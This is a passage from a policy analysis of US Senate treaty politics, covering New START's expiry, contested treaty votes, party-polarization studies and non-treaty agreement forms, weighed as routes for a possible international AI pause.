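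In September 2025 Putin proposed that the United States and Russia informally keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Such an understanding would have been a political commitment and would not have needed the Senate's consent. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. In a post that day, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026), Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said American experts should work on a new and modernized treaty. Russia declared itself no longer bound, but a few days later its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

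The Trump administration wanted a treaty that covered Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal. The Senate had raised both issues in 2010, when it required Obama to seek talks with Russia on tactical weapons and asked future presidents to consult it if another country's nuclear expansion threatened American security. The Senate's condition could not make Russia agree, and no agreement on tactical weapons followed. China refused to join disarmament talks in February 2026, arguing that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first.

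No treaty has replaced New START. In October 2026 Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that, for the first time since the 1970s, Russia and the United States had no arms control treaty, no unspoken understanding and no negotiations on limits. Some Cold War agreements to prevent accidental war were still in force, but they did not limit weapons.

On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Reuters afterward that limits would be "a very hard thing for me as a president to do", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*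 considers an agreement to announce missile launches in advance more realistic in the short term. It also suggests that the three countries might one day voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would probably not exceed even if it loaded every launcher it has.

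## Treaty votes from 2012 to 2022, and what studies say about party

On December 4, 2012, two years after approving New START, the Senate rejected the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a UN treaty that aims to secure equal rights for disabled people. The treaty had been in force since 2008, and Obama had signed it in 2009. Senators voted 61–38 in favor (Voteview, *Key Vote 112th Congress > Senate > Vote 454*), five votes short of the required two-thirds, which was 66 of the 99 senators voting (Human Rights Watch 2012).

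### The Disabilities Convention

The convention drew on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed in 1990. Republican Senator John McCain recalled that signing in a speech when the Senate took up the treaty, printed in the Congressional Record's *Executive Session* (2012). Bob Dole, a former Republican majority leader and a disabled veteran, came to the chamber for the vote. Dole and other supporters argued that the treaty would raise other countries to the American standard without changing American law, according to Wireless RERC's *Senate Votes No on the U.N. Convention on the Rights of Persons* (2012).

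Opponents raised concerns about sovereignty. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said the treaty could stop parents from homeschooling disabled children. Eagle Forum (2012), a conservative group that urged senators to vote no, claimed it would give the United Nations unprecedented authority over American businesses. The Iowa politics blog Bleeding Heartland reported that other activists saw a "hidden abortion agenda" in it.

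According to the blog, eight Republicans joined all 53 members of the Democratic caucus, but the treaty needed 13 Republican votes. The eight were Kelly Ayotte, John Barrasso, Scott Brown, Susan Collins, Richard Lugar, McCain, Lisa Murkowski and Olympia Snowe.

Some senators said they objected to the timing. According to Deaf News Today's *Another Treaty Vote?* (2012), 36 senators, enough to defeat any treaty, had signed a letter refusing to approve one between the election and the start of the new Congress. But ten of the 13 Republicans who had voted for New START, also between an election and a new Congress, were still in the Senate. Five of them now voted no: Lamar Alexander, Thad Cochran, Bob Corker, Johnny Isakson and Mike Johanns. Their support would have brought the treaty to 66 votes.

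Support from elder statesmen was not enough on its own. In 2010 Obama had also offered senators concessions in return for their votes, and the military had wanted the treaty. In 2012 he had little to offer, and the hesitant senators were hearing mainly from conservative activists. They also had reason to fear a primary challenge, because Lugar had lost his primary that May to a challenger who attacked his cooperation with Democrats.

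As PolitiFact noted, the next Congress could still take up the treaty, and the Democratic caucus would grow by two. Obama would then have needed 12 Republicans if every senator voted. Three of the eight Republicans who had supported him left the Senate in January 2013, and the Senate did not vote on the treaty again in that Congress.

### The Law of the Sea Convention

The Senate never voted on the Law of the Sea Convention, which sets rules for navigation, fishing and mining in the oceans. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1994. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, use it as their main example of a treaty that stalled despite having enough support. Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all listed it as a priority, and according to a 2009 news report, more than two-thirds of the Senate favored it.

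In 2012, John Kerry held committee hearings on the Law of the Sea Convention, where military commanders and business leaders spoke in favor of it. By mid-July, 34 Republican senators had said they would vote against it. Many objected that an international seabed authority would collect royalties from American companies. Even if the other 13 Republicans and all 53 members of the Democratic caucus had voted for the treaty, it would have had 66 votes, one short of the two-thirds required with every senator present.

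These declarations weaken the example. Either the two-thirds majority of 2009 had disappeared within three years, or it had never been firm. Senators risk nothing by telling a reporter that they like a treaty when no vote is pending. The 34 also stopped the treaty without a roll-call vote, so their opposition is missing from the usual evidence of how senators treat treaties.

### The Kigali Amendment

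On September 21, 2022, the Senate consented to the next contested environmental treaty, the Kigali Amendment, by 69–27. The amendment extends the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs had replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does.

According to the roll call in the Congressional Record, 21 Republicans voted yes and 27 voted no. With 96 senators present, the treaty needed 64 votes. The 48 Democrats and independents who attended all voted for it, so it needed 16 Republican votes and got five more than that. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, voted yes, and his deputy, John Thune, voted no.

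Manufacturers probably did the most to win those votes. The National Association of Manufacturers, which had campaigned against Kyoto in 1997, supported Kigali along with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the companies that made the chemicals. Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, told the Senate that American producers led the world in HFC substitutes while Chinese producers had stayed with the older gases. If the United States did not join, he said in the Congressional Record, other members would shut American companies out of their markets. The State Department predicted 33,000 new manufacturing jobs and $12.5 billion in investment over ten years, and IIR's *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment* repeats those figures. The administration was seeking votes, but the companies' own lobbying suggests that they expected to gain. NRDC's *Senate Ratifies Amendment to Global Treaty Phasing-Down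 Super-pollutant HFCs* notes that environmental groups wanted the treaty too.

The companies had already obtained a domestic law. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which ordered an 85 percent cut in HFCs by 2036, on the same schedule as Kigali. National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022) explained that consent therefore had little direct legal effect at home. American companies would have to make the cuts whether or not the country joined, and joining would let them keep their export markets. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, said she voted yes because Congress had already passed the necessary law and the treaty gave regulators no new powers.

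Barrasso chaired the committee that developed the law in 2020, but he voted against the treaty in 2022. He and others like him may have accepted the limits but objected to making an international commitment, or to how the treaty treated China.

The Kigali Amendment limits China's HFCs, but the Montreal Protocol classes China as a developing country, so it can start cutting them later and has until 2045 to finish. Two Republicans, Mike Lee of Utah and Dan Sullivan of Alaska, proposed an amendment to the Senate's resolution of ratification. It declared that China is not a developing country and required the secretary of state to propose removing China from the protocol's list of such countries. The Senate adopted their amendment 96–0.

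It is unclear how many votes this won. Lee and Sullivan both voted against the treaty afterward, much as Jon Kyl had opposed New START after writing conditions into it. The Senate had also invoked cloture before it adopted the amendment, so at least 60 senators had already voted to move toward a decision. Menendez pointed out that China's status would be the same whether or not the United States joined. But supporters lost nothing by accepting the condition. It only required the government to make a proposal, which the other parties could refuse, and it gave Republicans an answer to anyone who accused them of favoring China.

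The two votes that day come close to showing how many Republicans would support a climate treaty that bound China, a question the Byrd-Hagel resolution left open. All 48 Republicans present agreed about China's status, and 21 of them, or 44 percent, then voted for the treaty. That is more support than the Kyoto debate suggested, but Kigali was far cheaper for the United States than a limit on carbon dioxide.

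The Kigali vote is less encouraging when compared with the vote on the original Montreal Protocol, which the Senate approved 83–0 in 1988, also with industry support. According to Menendez, the four earlier amendments to that treaty also passed by overwhelming majorities. In 2022, more than half of the Republicans voting opposed the Kigali amendment. By then the president was a Democrat and China was a much stronger competitor, and it is impossible to tell from the vote which mattered more to them. Some Republicans had asked President Trump to submit Kigali, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

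An AI pause could also start with a domestic law and add a treaty afterward. This order worked for the Kigali Amendment because the affected companies wanted both, but companies that build advanced AI might resist the law as strongly as the treaty.

### Finland and Sweden

Seven weeks before the Kigali vote, the same senators voted 95–1 to approve Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO. Josh Hawley of Missouri voted no and Rand Paul of Kentucky voted present. Three others were absent, so at least 22 of the 27 Republicans who later opposed Kigali had supported another treaty from President Biden.

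Republicans were therefore still willing to approve a Democratic president's treaty quickly, at least when it added military allies a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Treaties that enlarge NATO have usually moved fast. Kelley and Pevehouse count two months from signature to consent for an earlier group of members in 2003, under Bush. Enlarging NATO placed no limit on what the United States could build, test or emit, so these votes are weak evidence of how senators would treat an AI pause.

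### Republican support for arms control since 1963

Individual votes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of party, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many treaties. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) lists the major arms control agreements that the United States signed with the Soviet Union or Russia between 1963 and 2010, and gives the share of each party's voting senators who supported them. The table below averages these shares by the party of the president who signed, with one correction. The paper records 90 percent Democratic support for New START, but no Democrat voted against it, so the table uses 100 percent.

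| Party of the president who signed | Years signed | Agreements voted on | Average Republican support | Average Democratic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 1963–1968 | 3 | 85% | 90% |
| Republican | 1972–1993 | 8 | 95% | 99% |
| Democratic | 1996–2010 | 2 | 20% | 100% |
| Republican | 2002 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Democrats supported nearly every agreement. Republicans supported their own presidents' agreements throughout, and in the 1960s they supported Democratic presidents' treaties almost as strongly as Democrats did. The party gap appears only in the third row, which is based on the test ban treaty and New START.

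The president who signs a treaty may matter more than the one in office when the Senate votes. George H. W. Bush signed START II, and 91 percent of Republicans voted for it in 1996, when Clinton was president. Bush also signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the list leaves out, but only 53 percent of Republicans supported it in 1997, also under Clinton. A Republican president's signature evidently helped win Republican votes but did not guarantee them.

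Two earlier studies also found party increasingly important in treaty votes, according to Gyung-Ho Jeong, who studied whether voters' opinions influence senators on arms control. One, by DeLaet and Scott (2006), covered arms control in the Senate from 1960 to 2001. Most of those years came before the parties divided sharply over such treaties, and the 1999 test ban vote falls near the end. So few treaties reach the floor that a single lopsided vote can strongly influence a trend.

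*President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (Peake, Krutz and Hughes, 2012) found that in his first three years Obama made executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but used treaties far less. This fits a president who feared a polarized Senate, but it covers only three years of one presidency. Obama may also have had fewer treaties to send to the Senate. Kelley and Pevehouse found that the United States had signed at least four multilateral treaties every year until 2003, but one or none in some later years.

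Party also affects the terms of consent. Auerswald and Maltzman (2003) studied the conditions that the Senate attaches to treaties and concluded that conservative Senates and conservative pivotal senators (those whose votes decide whether a treaty reaches two-thirds) systematically add more reservations. Their result concerns ideology rather than party, though the two have grown closer as conservative Democrats have left the Senate. If conservatives often bargain for conditions and then vote yes, a count of yes votes misses part of their influence. But some senators who wrote conditions into New START and Kigali still voted no.

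*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) combines historical evidence with estimates of senators' ideology and concludes that polarization and electoral politics best explain the opposition to New START. On this account, holding the vote after the 2010 elections made it politically safe enough for a few moderate Republicans to support the treaty. But researchers usually estimate a senator's ideology from past votes, which already reflect party pressure, so the estimates cannot fully distinguish a senator who dislikes arms control from one who is following party leaders.

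### Why a hawkish president pays less

Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president can make agreements with an adversary, but has to offer senators more than a hawkish one would to get them ratified. They call the difference the ratification premium. Their argument departs from the common view that only Nixon could go to China because nobody suspected him of being soft on communism.

They start with a formula for what each American politician wants:

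U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, and f is the adversary's share. The first part is the share left for everything else. The fraction m / (m + f) is American military effort relative to the total, which determines American influence abroad. The weight g is how much a politician values that influence, so hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

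In a made-up example of this problem, both countries spend 25 percent of their resources on the military, and a treaty would cut both to 16 percent. The senator whose vote decides the outcome has g = 1, and the president, who is more dovish, has g = 0.64.

| Outcome | Senator's score | President's score |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| Treaty, and the adversary complies | 1.34 | 1.16 |
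| Treaty, and the adversary cheats | 1.23 | 1.09 |

The senator wants the treaty only if the adversary will comply. The dovish president wants it in either case, because he wants to spend less on the military. The president knows from intelligence reports what the adversary is likely to do, but the senator does not. If a hawkish president signed, the senator could infer that the treaty was safe, since a hawk would not sign one he expected the adversary to break. The senator cannot infer this when the dovish president signs, because he would sign either way.

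The president therefore needs an endorser, a senator who has the same information and is hawkish enough to oppose an unsafe treaty. The endorser can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Other senators know about this deal and can still trust the endorsement. The endorser would demand more to support a treaty he knew to be unsafe, so a moderate demand is a sign that the treaty is sound.

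In the model, party matters because opposition senators benefit from denying the president a victory. This benefit has exactly the same effect on votes as extra hawkishness. For every partisan senator, there is a more hawkish one with no partisan motive who would vote the same way whatever the president offered. A roll call therefore cannot show whether a senator voted out of partisanship or hawkishness. Polarization makes opposition senators more hawkish relative to a Democratic president, more eager to see him lose, or both. In each case, he must offer more to win their votes, settle for smaller cuts, or avoid the Senate.

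Kreps and colleagues test the argument on two pairs of agreements. Nixon's concessions in 1972 included a new submarine and the B-1 bomber, which Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said they were "determined to do anyway". Carter had canceled the B-1, and he needed Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defense, to endorse SALT II. Nunn and two colleagues asked for the defense budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation. Carter had requested 3 percent, and on December 12, 1979, he announced about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month.

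The authors conclude that Carter nearly succeeded, and they cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who believed the treaty would have passed in August. The evidence is mixed. The Senate held no vote in August, and five days after Carter's announcement, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him about America's slipping military position, so the announcement had apparently not satisfied Nunn, who had set the terms.

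The second pair of treaties, Bush's Moscow Treaty and Obama's New START, are more alike, since both cut long-range warheads. Kerry called the Moscow Treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", but he and every other Democrat present voted for it because they preferred a weak treaty to none. To win consent for New START, Obama had to promise a costly modernization of the arsenal. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy for Obama, said that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, said openly that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively.

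These cases support the idea of a premium, but there are only four, and the paired cases differ in more than the president's party. Russia invaded Georgia between the Moscow Treaty and New START, for instance. The study measures hawkishness by senators' general left-right voting records, which place Nunn as more dovish than the pivotal senator, though his colleagues did not see him that way. The model also leaves out senators who can stop a treaty from reaching the floor. Helms, for example, allowed a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention in return for the State Department reorganization, but he never endorsed the treaty.

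The authors warn that the argument may fit other subjects less well. Few interest groups care about arms control, so a president can deal with one or two expert senators. On trade, many companies lobby and supply senators with their own information, and the president has more people to satisfy. An AI pause would probably resemble trade in this respect, because it would restrict some of the country's richest companies.

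### What slows a treaty down

Kelley and Pevehouse estimated how quickly treaties moved from signature to submission to the Senate, and from submission to consent, rather than studying votes. They followed 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed since 1945, leaving out those it had finished with by 1967, and tracked them to 2011. Presidents sent 320 of these to the Senate, and the country ratified 268.

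Party mattered most in the first stage. Republican presidents took about two years longer than Democrats to submit a treaty, or nearly twice as long. Presidents also waited longer when the most conservative senator was further to the right, which suggests they expected trouble. In the second stage, the president's party made no clear difference, but a Foreign Relations Committee chair who was one standard deviation more conservative added about two and a half years.

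The most surprising result is that presidents with many allies in Congress submitted treaties more slowly. The authors think this is because treaties win few votes at elections, so a president with a friendly Congress prefers to use the Senate's time for domestic laws. Their other results fit this explanation. The Senate passes fewer major bills in years when a president is running for reelection, and it acted on treaties about 40 percent faster in those years. Treaties that needed a separate law to carry them out took about 55 percent longer. Kigali avoided that delay because Congress had already passed the AIM Act.

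The study excludes bilateral treaties, so it does not cover SALT, START or New START. Most of the treaties it includes were uncontroversial, and some of its results meet only the 10 percent significance level. The Disabilities Convention and the Law of the Sea Convention both stalled in a year when a president was running for reelection. Free time on the Senate calendar evidently helps a treaty much less when a third of the Senate opposes it.

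### Treaties that never reach a vote

Presidents decide which treaties the Senate votes on, which weakens all the vote counts as evidence. If presidents hold back treaties they expect to lose, the remaining votes make the Senate look more cooperative than it is. This bias is greater for Democratic presidents, who need more votes from the other party.

A hypothetical case shows how large the distortion can be. A Democratic president signs four treaties that would get 4, 8, 20 and 28 Republican votes, and each needs 17 to pass. He submits only the last two. A Republican president signs four treaties that would each get 40 Republican votes, and submits them all. The recorded average is 24 Republican votes for the Democrat's treaties and 40 for the Republican's, a gap of 16. If the Senate had voted on all eight treaties, the Democrat's average would have been 15 and the gap 25, so the recorded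 votes understate the effect of party by more than a third.

Presidents sometimes avoid Senate votes they expect to lose. Clinton never submitted Kyoto, and Obama never asked for a second vote on the test ban. In 1995 Clinton wanted to send the Senate the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but Helms and 26 other senators proposed a resolution urging him not to. None of these decisions counts as a Republican vote against a treaty. Avoiding such votes may also explain why Kreps and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties in how often their presidents' arms control agreements won approval. If so, the parties differ in what their presidents give up to win approval and in which treaties they never submit.

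The distortion runs in both directions, because the recorded votes also leave out some of the easiest successes. The Senate approves many popular treaties without a roll call, as it did with the climate convention of 1992. Presidents also hold treaties back for other reasons. As a senator, Obama had urged Bush to submit the UN tobacco treaty, but as president he had still not submitted it by 2012, perhaps because he expected to lose or had more urgent business. Trump did not submit the Kigali Amendment, which then received 21 Republican votes under Biden.

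Kelley and Pevehouse tested for strategic delay by checking whether the treaties that presidents were likely to hold longest moved through the Senate at a different speed. They found no clear effect, but the test covers only treaties that presidents eventually submitted, so it misses any they held back for good because they expected them to fail. In arms control, the test ban may be the closest example of a treaty that reached a vote without a president choosing it for its chance of passing, because its supporters lost control of the schedule. It won far fewer Republican votes than New START, which Obama chose to bring to the floor.

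## Agreements made without a two-thirds vote, 1972–2026

A president who expects to lose a treaty vote can keep the treaty from the Senate, as Clinton did with Kyoto, or make the commitment in another legal form. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which don't require a two-thirds Senate vote. Most deal with routine business, but presidents have also used non-treaty commitments for arms limits, climate change and Iran's nuclear program.

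| Form | What it needs | What it can bind | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting, then ratification | The country under international law, and sometimes domestic law directly | Presidents have withdrawn without the Senate |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A law passed by both houses and signed by the president | The country under international law, and domestic law through the statute | On its own terms, or by withdrawal, which the statute may restrict |
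| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president's acceptance and a constitutional power to support it | The country under international law, but it cannot override a statute | The president can end it alone |
| Political commitment | The president's promise | Nobody, legally | The president can drop it at any time |

### SALT I and the joint resolution

Congress can authorize a congressional-executive agreement in advance, by telling the president what kind of agreement he may make, or it can approve a text he has already signed. In 1972 Nixon asked Congress to approve the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. He had signed it in Moscow on May 26, along with the ABM Treaty. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the Interim Agreement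 as a holding action that gave negotiators time to work on a fuller one.

The State Department (1972) advised Nixon to send the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses, because the Interim Agreement was limited in scope and duration and a treaty would follow. The House approved the agreement 330–7 on August 18 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*).

Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat, objected to the missile numbers. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. Officials replied that the United States was ahead in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and technology generally. Jackson answered that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers", according to an article in the Congressional Record (1972). He dropped a harsher proposal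 that had threatened to cancel the agreement, and the administration came to agree with him. His remaining amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones.

The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment 56–35 on September 14, by Voteview's count, and the House accepted it 308–4 eleven days later. Nixon signed the joint resolution on September 30, and the Interim Agreement took effect on October 3. The amendment worked much like a declaration attached to a treaty. It did not change the agreement, but the Senate used it to tell the president what it would expect of the next one. Senators therefore bargained over the joint resolution much as they would have over a treaty.

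Nixon was probably not trying to avoid the two-thirds requirement. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty 88–2 in August, and until 1975 ending a filibuster took two-thirds of the senators voting. A determined minority could therefore have stopped a joint resolution about as easily as a treaty. SALT I is good evidence that Congress can approve an arms limit by ordinary law, but it provides little evidence of whether that route can work for an agreement that lacks 67 votes.

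Presidents have rarely asked Congress to approve arms control agreements by law instead of sending them to the Senate as treaties. A State Department lawyer wrote in a 1988 memo that, with one exception, every significant arms control agreement of the previous few decades had gone to the Senate as a treaty. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) quotes the memo and finds only two other military agreements since 1970 that Congress had approved by law, both about monitoring and peacekeeping in the Sinai.

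When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, negotiators had not finished SALT II. Each government announced separately that it would keep to the old limits in the meantime, replacing a binding agreement with two political commitments.

### Is a joint resolution constitutional?

The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on congressional-executive agreements. In its 1996 opinion, the Justice Department called their constitutionality "firmly established", but it was advising the White House, which benefits from being able to choose between these agreements and treaties. The department argued that Congress can approve arms limits under its powers over war, peace and defense. For instance, Congress ended the war with Germany by joint resolution in 1921, after the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles.

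Some scholars disagree. Laurence Tribe argued in 1995 that important agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. In 2001, John Yoo argued more narrowly that arms control required a treaty, but he accepted ordinary laws for agreements on subjects the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as foreign commerce. By Yoo's test, Congress could probably approve limits on commercial AI training by law, while limits on military AI would need the votes of 67 senators.

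A court is unlikely to settle the matter. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) sued because Congress had approved it by ordinary law, an appeals court held that the choice of form was a political question. The State Department lists eight factors for choosing a form, including the risks to the nation as a whole, past practice with similar agreements, the preference of Congress and the agreement's duration. For an AI pause, the risks and the history of arms control would favor a treaty, while a short initial term like that of SALT I would favor an agreement.

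### The Paris Agreement

An executive agreement made on the president's own authority does not go to Congress for approval. Nixon's 1973 agreement to end American participation in the Vietnam War was one. Such an agreement binds the country internationally, but lower courts have refused to let one override a federal statute. Mulligan writes that if Congress objects and the president's own power over the subject is unclear, it is uncertain whether courts would give the agreement effect.

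Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in September 2016 without asking Congress. In addition to relying on the Constitution, his lawyers argued that existing laws already allowed him to carry out the agreement, and they could point to the climate convention that the Senate had approved in 1992. Some scholars accept an agreement with this combined basis as a new kind of executive agreement. Critics reply that authority to regulate emissions at home does not allow a president to make promises about them to other countries.

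Obama's position depended on the Paris Agreement containing no binding emissions target. When the Foreign Relations Committee approved the 1992 convention, it said that any later agreement with targets and timetables would have to come to the Senate. The Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a plan, update it every five years and report its emissions. Countries choose their own targets and have no legal obligation to meet them. Obama's target was to cut emissions to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025.

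On December 12, 2015, hours before the conference was due to adopt the agreement, American officials found a word in the final text that threatened this design. The text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emissions cuts, where the officials said earlier drafts had used "should". In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal duty, and this one would have applied only to developed countries. John Kerry, by then secretary of state, told the French hosts that the United States could not join on those terms. Negotiating the word openly might have encouraged other governments to reopen their own compromises, so the hosts treated it as a drafting error. A UN official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

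Opponents still said that Paris was a treaty and that Obama was evading the Senate, as Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation argued in 2016. Some also cited the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The law professor David Wirth, by contrast, had argued in 2015 that an emissions agreement did not necessarily need the Senate's consent or a new law.

Byrd-Hagel could not require a vote, because it only expressed the Senate's opinion. It also assumed that some climate agreements would need the Senate's consent, but didn't specify which ones. The Paris Agreement arguably met the resolution's main demand, since every country had to submit a plan on the same schedule and none accepted a binding cut. But China's plan let its emissions grow until about 2030 while American emissions were supposed to fall, an imbalance much like the one Byrd had complained about. Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, finds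 that the resolution influenced the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations, but seemed to play no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in the Paris Agreement.

Obama's reliance on existing law was a more practical weakness. His main tool for meeting the target was a regulation on power plants. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before he had joined the agreement, and ruled in 2022 that Congress had not authorized that kind of rule. A president who relied on existing law to limit AI would have the same problem. Export control laws let him restrict sales of advanced chips abroad, so he could probably carry out an agreement on chip exports, but he has no comparably clear power to stop an American company from training a model at home.

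### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The Obama and Trump administrations both treated the deal as a political commitment, according to The Iran Primer's *Legality of Withdrawing from Nuclear Deal*, although the UN Security Council's endorsement may have made some of its promises legally binding.

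Kerry told a House committee that month that he had not negotiated a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". He had led the successful campaign for New START and the failed one for the Disabilities Convention. The later votes on Kigali and NATO show that he was exaggerating, but he was right about this deal. Republicans held 54 Senate seats, and 47 Republican senators had already told Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke any agreement Congress had not approved.

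Congress insisted on reviewing the deal anyway. In May 2015 the Senate passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act 98–1, and the House passed it 400–25. The law required Obama to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran, whether or not it was legally binding. During the review, which lasted 60 days in this case, he could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed by statute. Congress could permanently bar him from lifting them by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but he could veto the resolution.

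On September 10, 2015, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to end debate on a resolution disapproving the Iran nuclear deal. They needed 60 votes, so the 42 Democrats and independents who voted no kept the resolution from reaching Obama. Even if it had reached him, the review law allowed 34 senators to save the deal by sustaining a veto, whereas 34 are enough to defeat a treaty. The Senate had accepted this procedure 98–1, giving up most of its power to stop the deal in exchange for a chance to vote on it.

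Obama could give Iran the sanctions relief he had promised without a new law because Congress had given the president the power to waive sanctions. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and used the same discretion to restore the sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* concludes that he probably had the authority both to leave and to restore them. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September 2025.

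A political commitment on AI would be just as easy to make and abandon. It might still be useful if each government already had the legal power to do what it promised. Since 2023 the executive branch has had to report important nonbinding agreements to Congress, except those made under military or intelligence authorities, which might include some agreements on AI.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Act

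Congress has restricted the forms the president can use for agreements to limit arms. A provision of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 remains in force in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. As it now stands, the government may not use that act or any other to "obligate" the country to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" if the effect would be "militarily significant", unless the president uses his treaty power or Congress authorizes the action through "further affirmative legislation".

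The provision thus rules out the method Obama used for Paris but allows the one Nixon used for SALT I. The Justice Department cited the provision in 1996 as evidence that Congress regards a law as an acceptable alternative to a treaty. The word "obligate" suggests that the provision does not cover political commitments. A president might also argue that it restricts only what he does under a statute, not under his constitutional powers. The provision covered any limit on the armed forces or armaments until 1994, when Congress narrowed it to "militarily significant" limits without defining the phrase.

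When the Senate approved a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider significant arms limits only as treaties. These declarations cannot repeal the statute, and a later Senate could still vote for a joint resolution, but they would give opponents of an AI pause a respectable procedural reason to vote no.

### Would limits on AI training or chips count?

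There is a good case that the act would cover an AI pause. Its definition of arms control, in the U.S. Code, covers "armaments of all kinds". An advanced AI system can help guide weapons, break into computer networks or plan military operations. A pause that applied to everyone would stop the Pentagon and its contractors from building such systems, and a limit on chips could restrict what the armed forces buy. If governments agreed to the pause partly because they feared these military uses, the president would struggle to claim that it had no military significance.

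The opposing argument relies on the ordinary meaning of "armaments", which is weapons. Private companies train most of the largest AI models and sell them mainly for civilian work. Another section of the same act lists programs involving "technology with potential military application" separately from programs for armaments. This suggests that Congress did not consider a technology an armament just because the armed forces could use it. A definition that broad would also cover fuel and steel. Kyoto was not an arms control agreement, even though Chuck Hagel warned in 1997 that its limits on fossil fuels would hamper the armed forces.

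Whether the act applied would probably depend on what the pause covered. A pause that bound military programs would very likely fall under it. There would be a stronger argument that a limit on commercial training alone fell outside it, but other countries might refuse to stop their own companies while the Pentagon carried on, and the agreement could fail as a result.

The question matters most if a president tries to impose a pause without Congress. Both readings allow Congress to approve a pause by law, and the president would almost certainly need a law anyway to make companies comply and punish those that did not.

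### Sixty senators and a House majority

If everyone votes, a treaty needs 67 senators. A congressional-executive agreement needs 218 members of the House, 60 senators for cloture, a simple majority of senators for final passage and the president's signature. If the president's party holds 53 Senate seats and all its senators support the agreement, it needs 14 votes from outside the party as a treaty and seven as a law, but the law must also pass the House.

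The five contested treaties that reached a final Senate vote between 1997 and 2022 give some idea of how much this would help. All five votes took place under Democratic presidents. The table is based on the assumption that senators who voted for a treaty would also have voted for cloture on a law approving it.

| Agreement | Senators in favor | Passed as a treaty | Enough for cloture on a law | Party controlling the House |
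|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74 | Yes | Yes | Republican |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 48 | No | No | Republican |
| New START, 2010 | 71 | Yes | Yes | Democratic |
| Disabilities Convention, 2012 | 61 | No | Yes | Republican |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 69 | Yes | Yes | Democratic |

Only the Disabilities Convention fell between the two thresholds, and a Republican House would probably have refused to pass it. Needing majorities in both houses might have made the Chemical Weapons Convention harder to approve, since Clinton would have had to win over House Republicans as well as Trent Lott and Jesse Helms. These five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that submitting an agreement as ordinary legislation rarely saves it when the party opposing the president controls the House.

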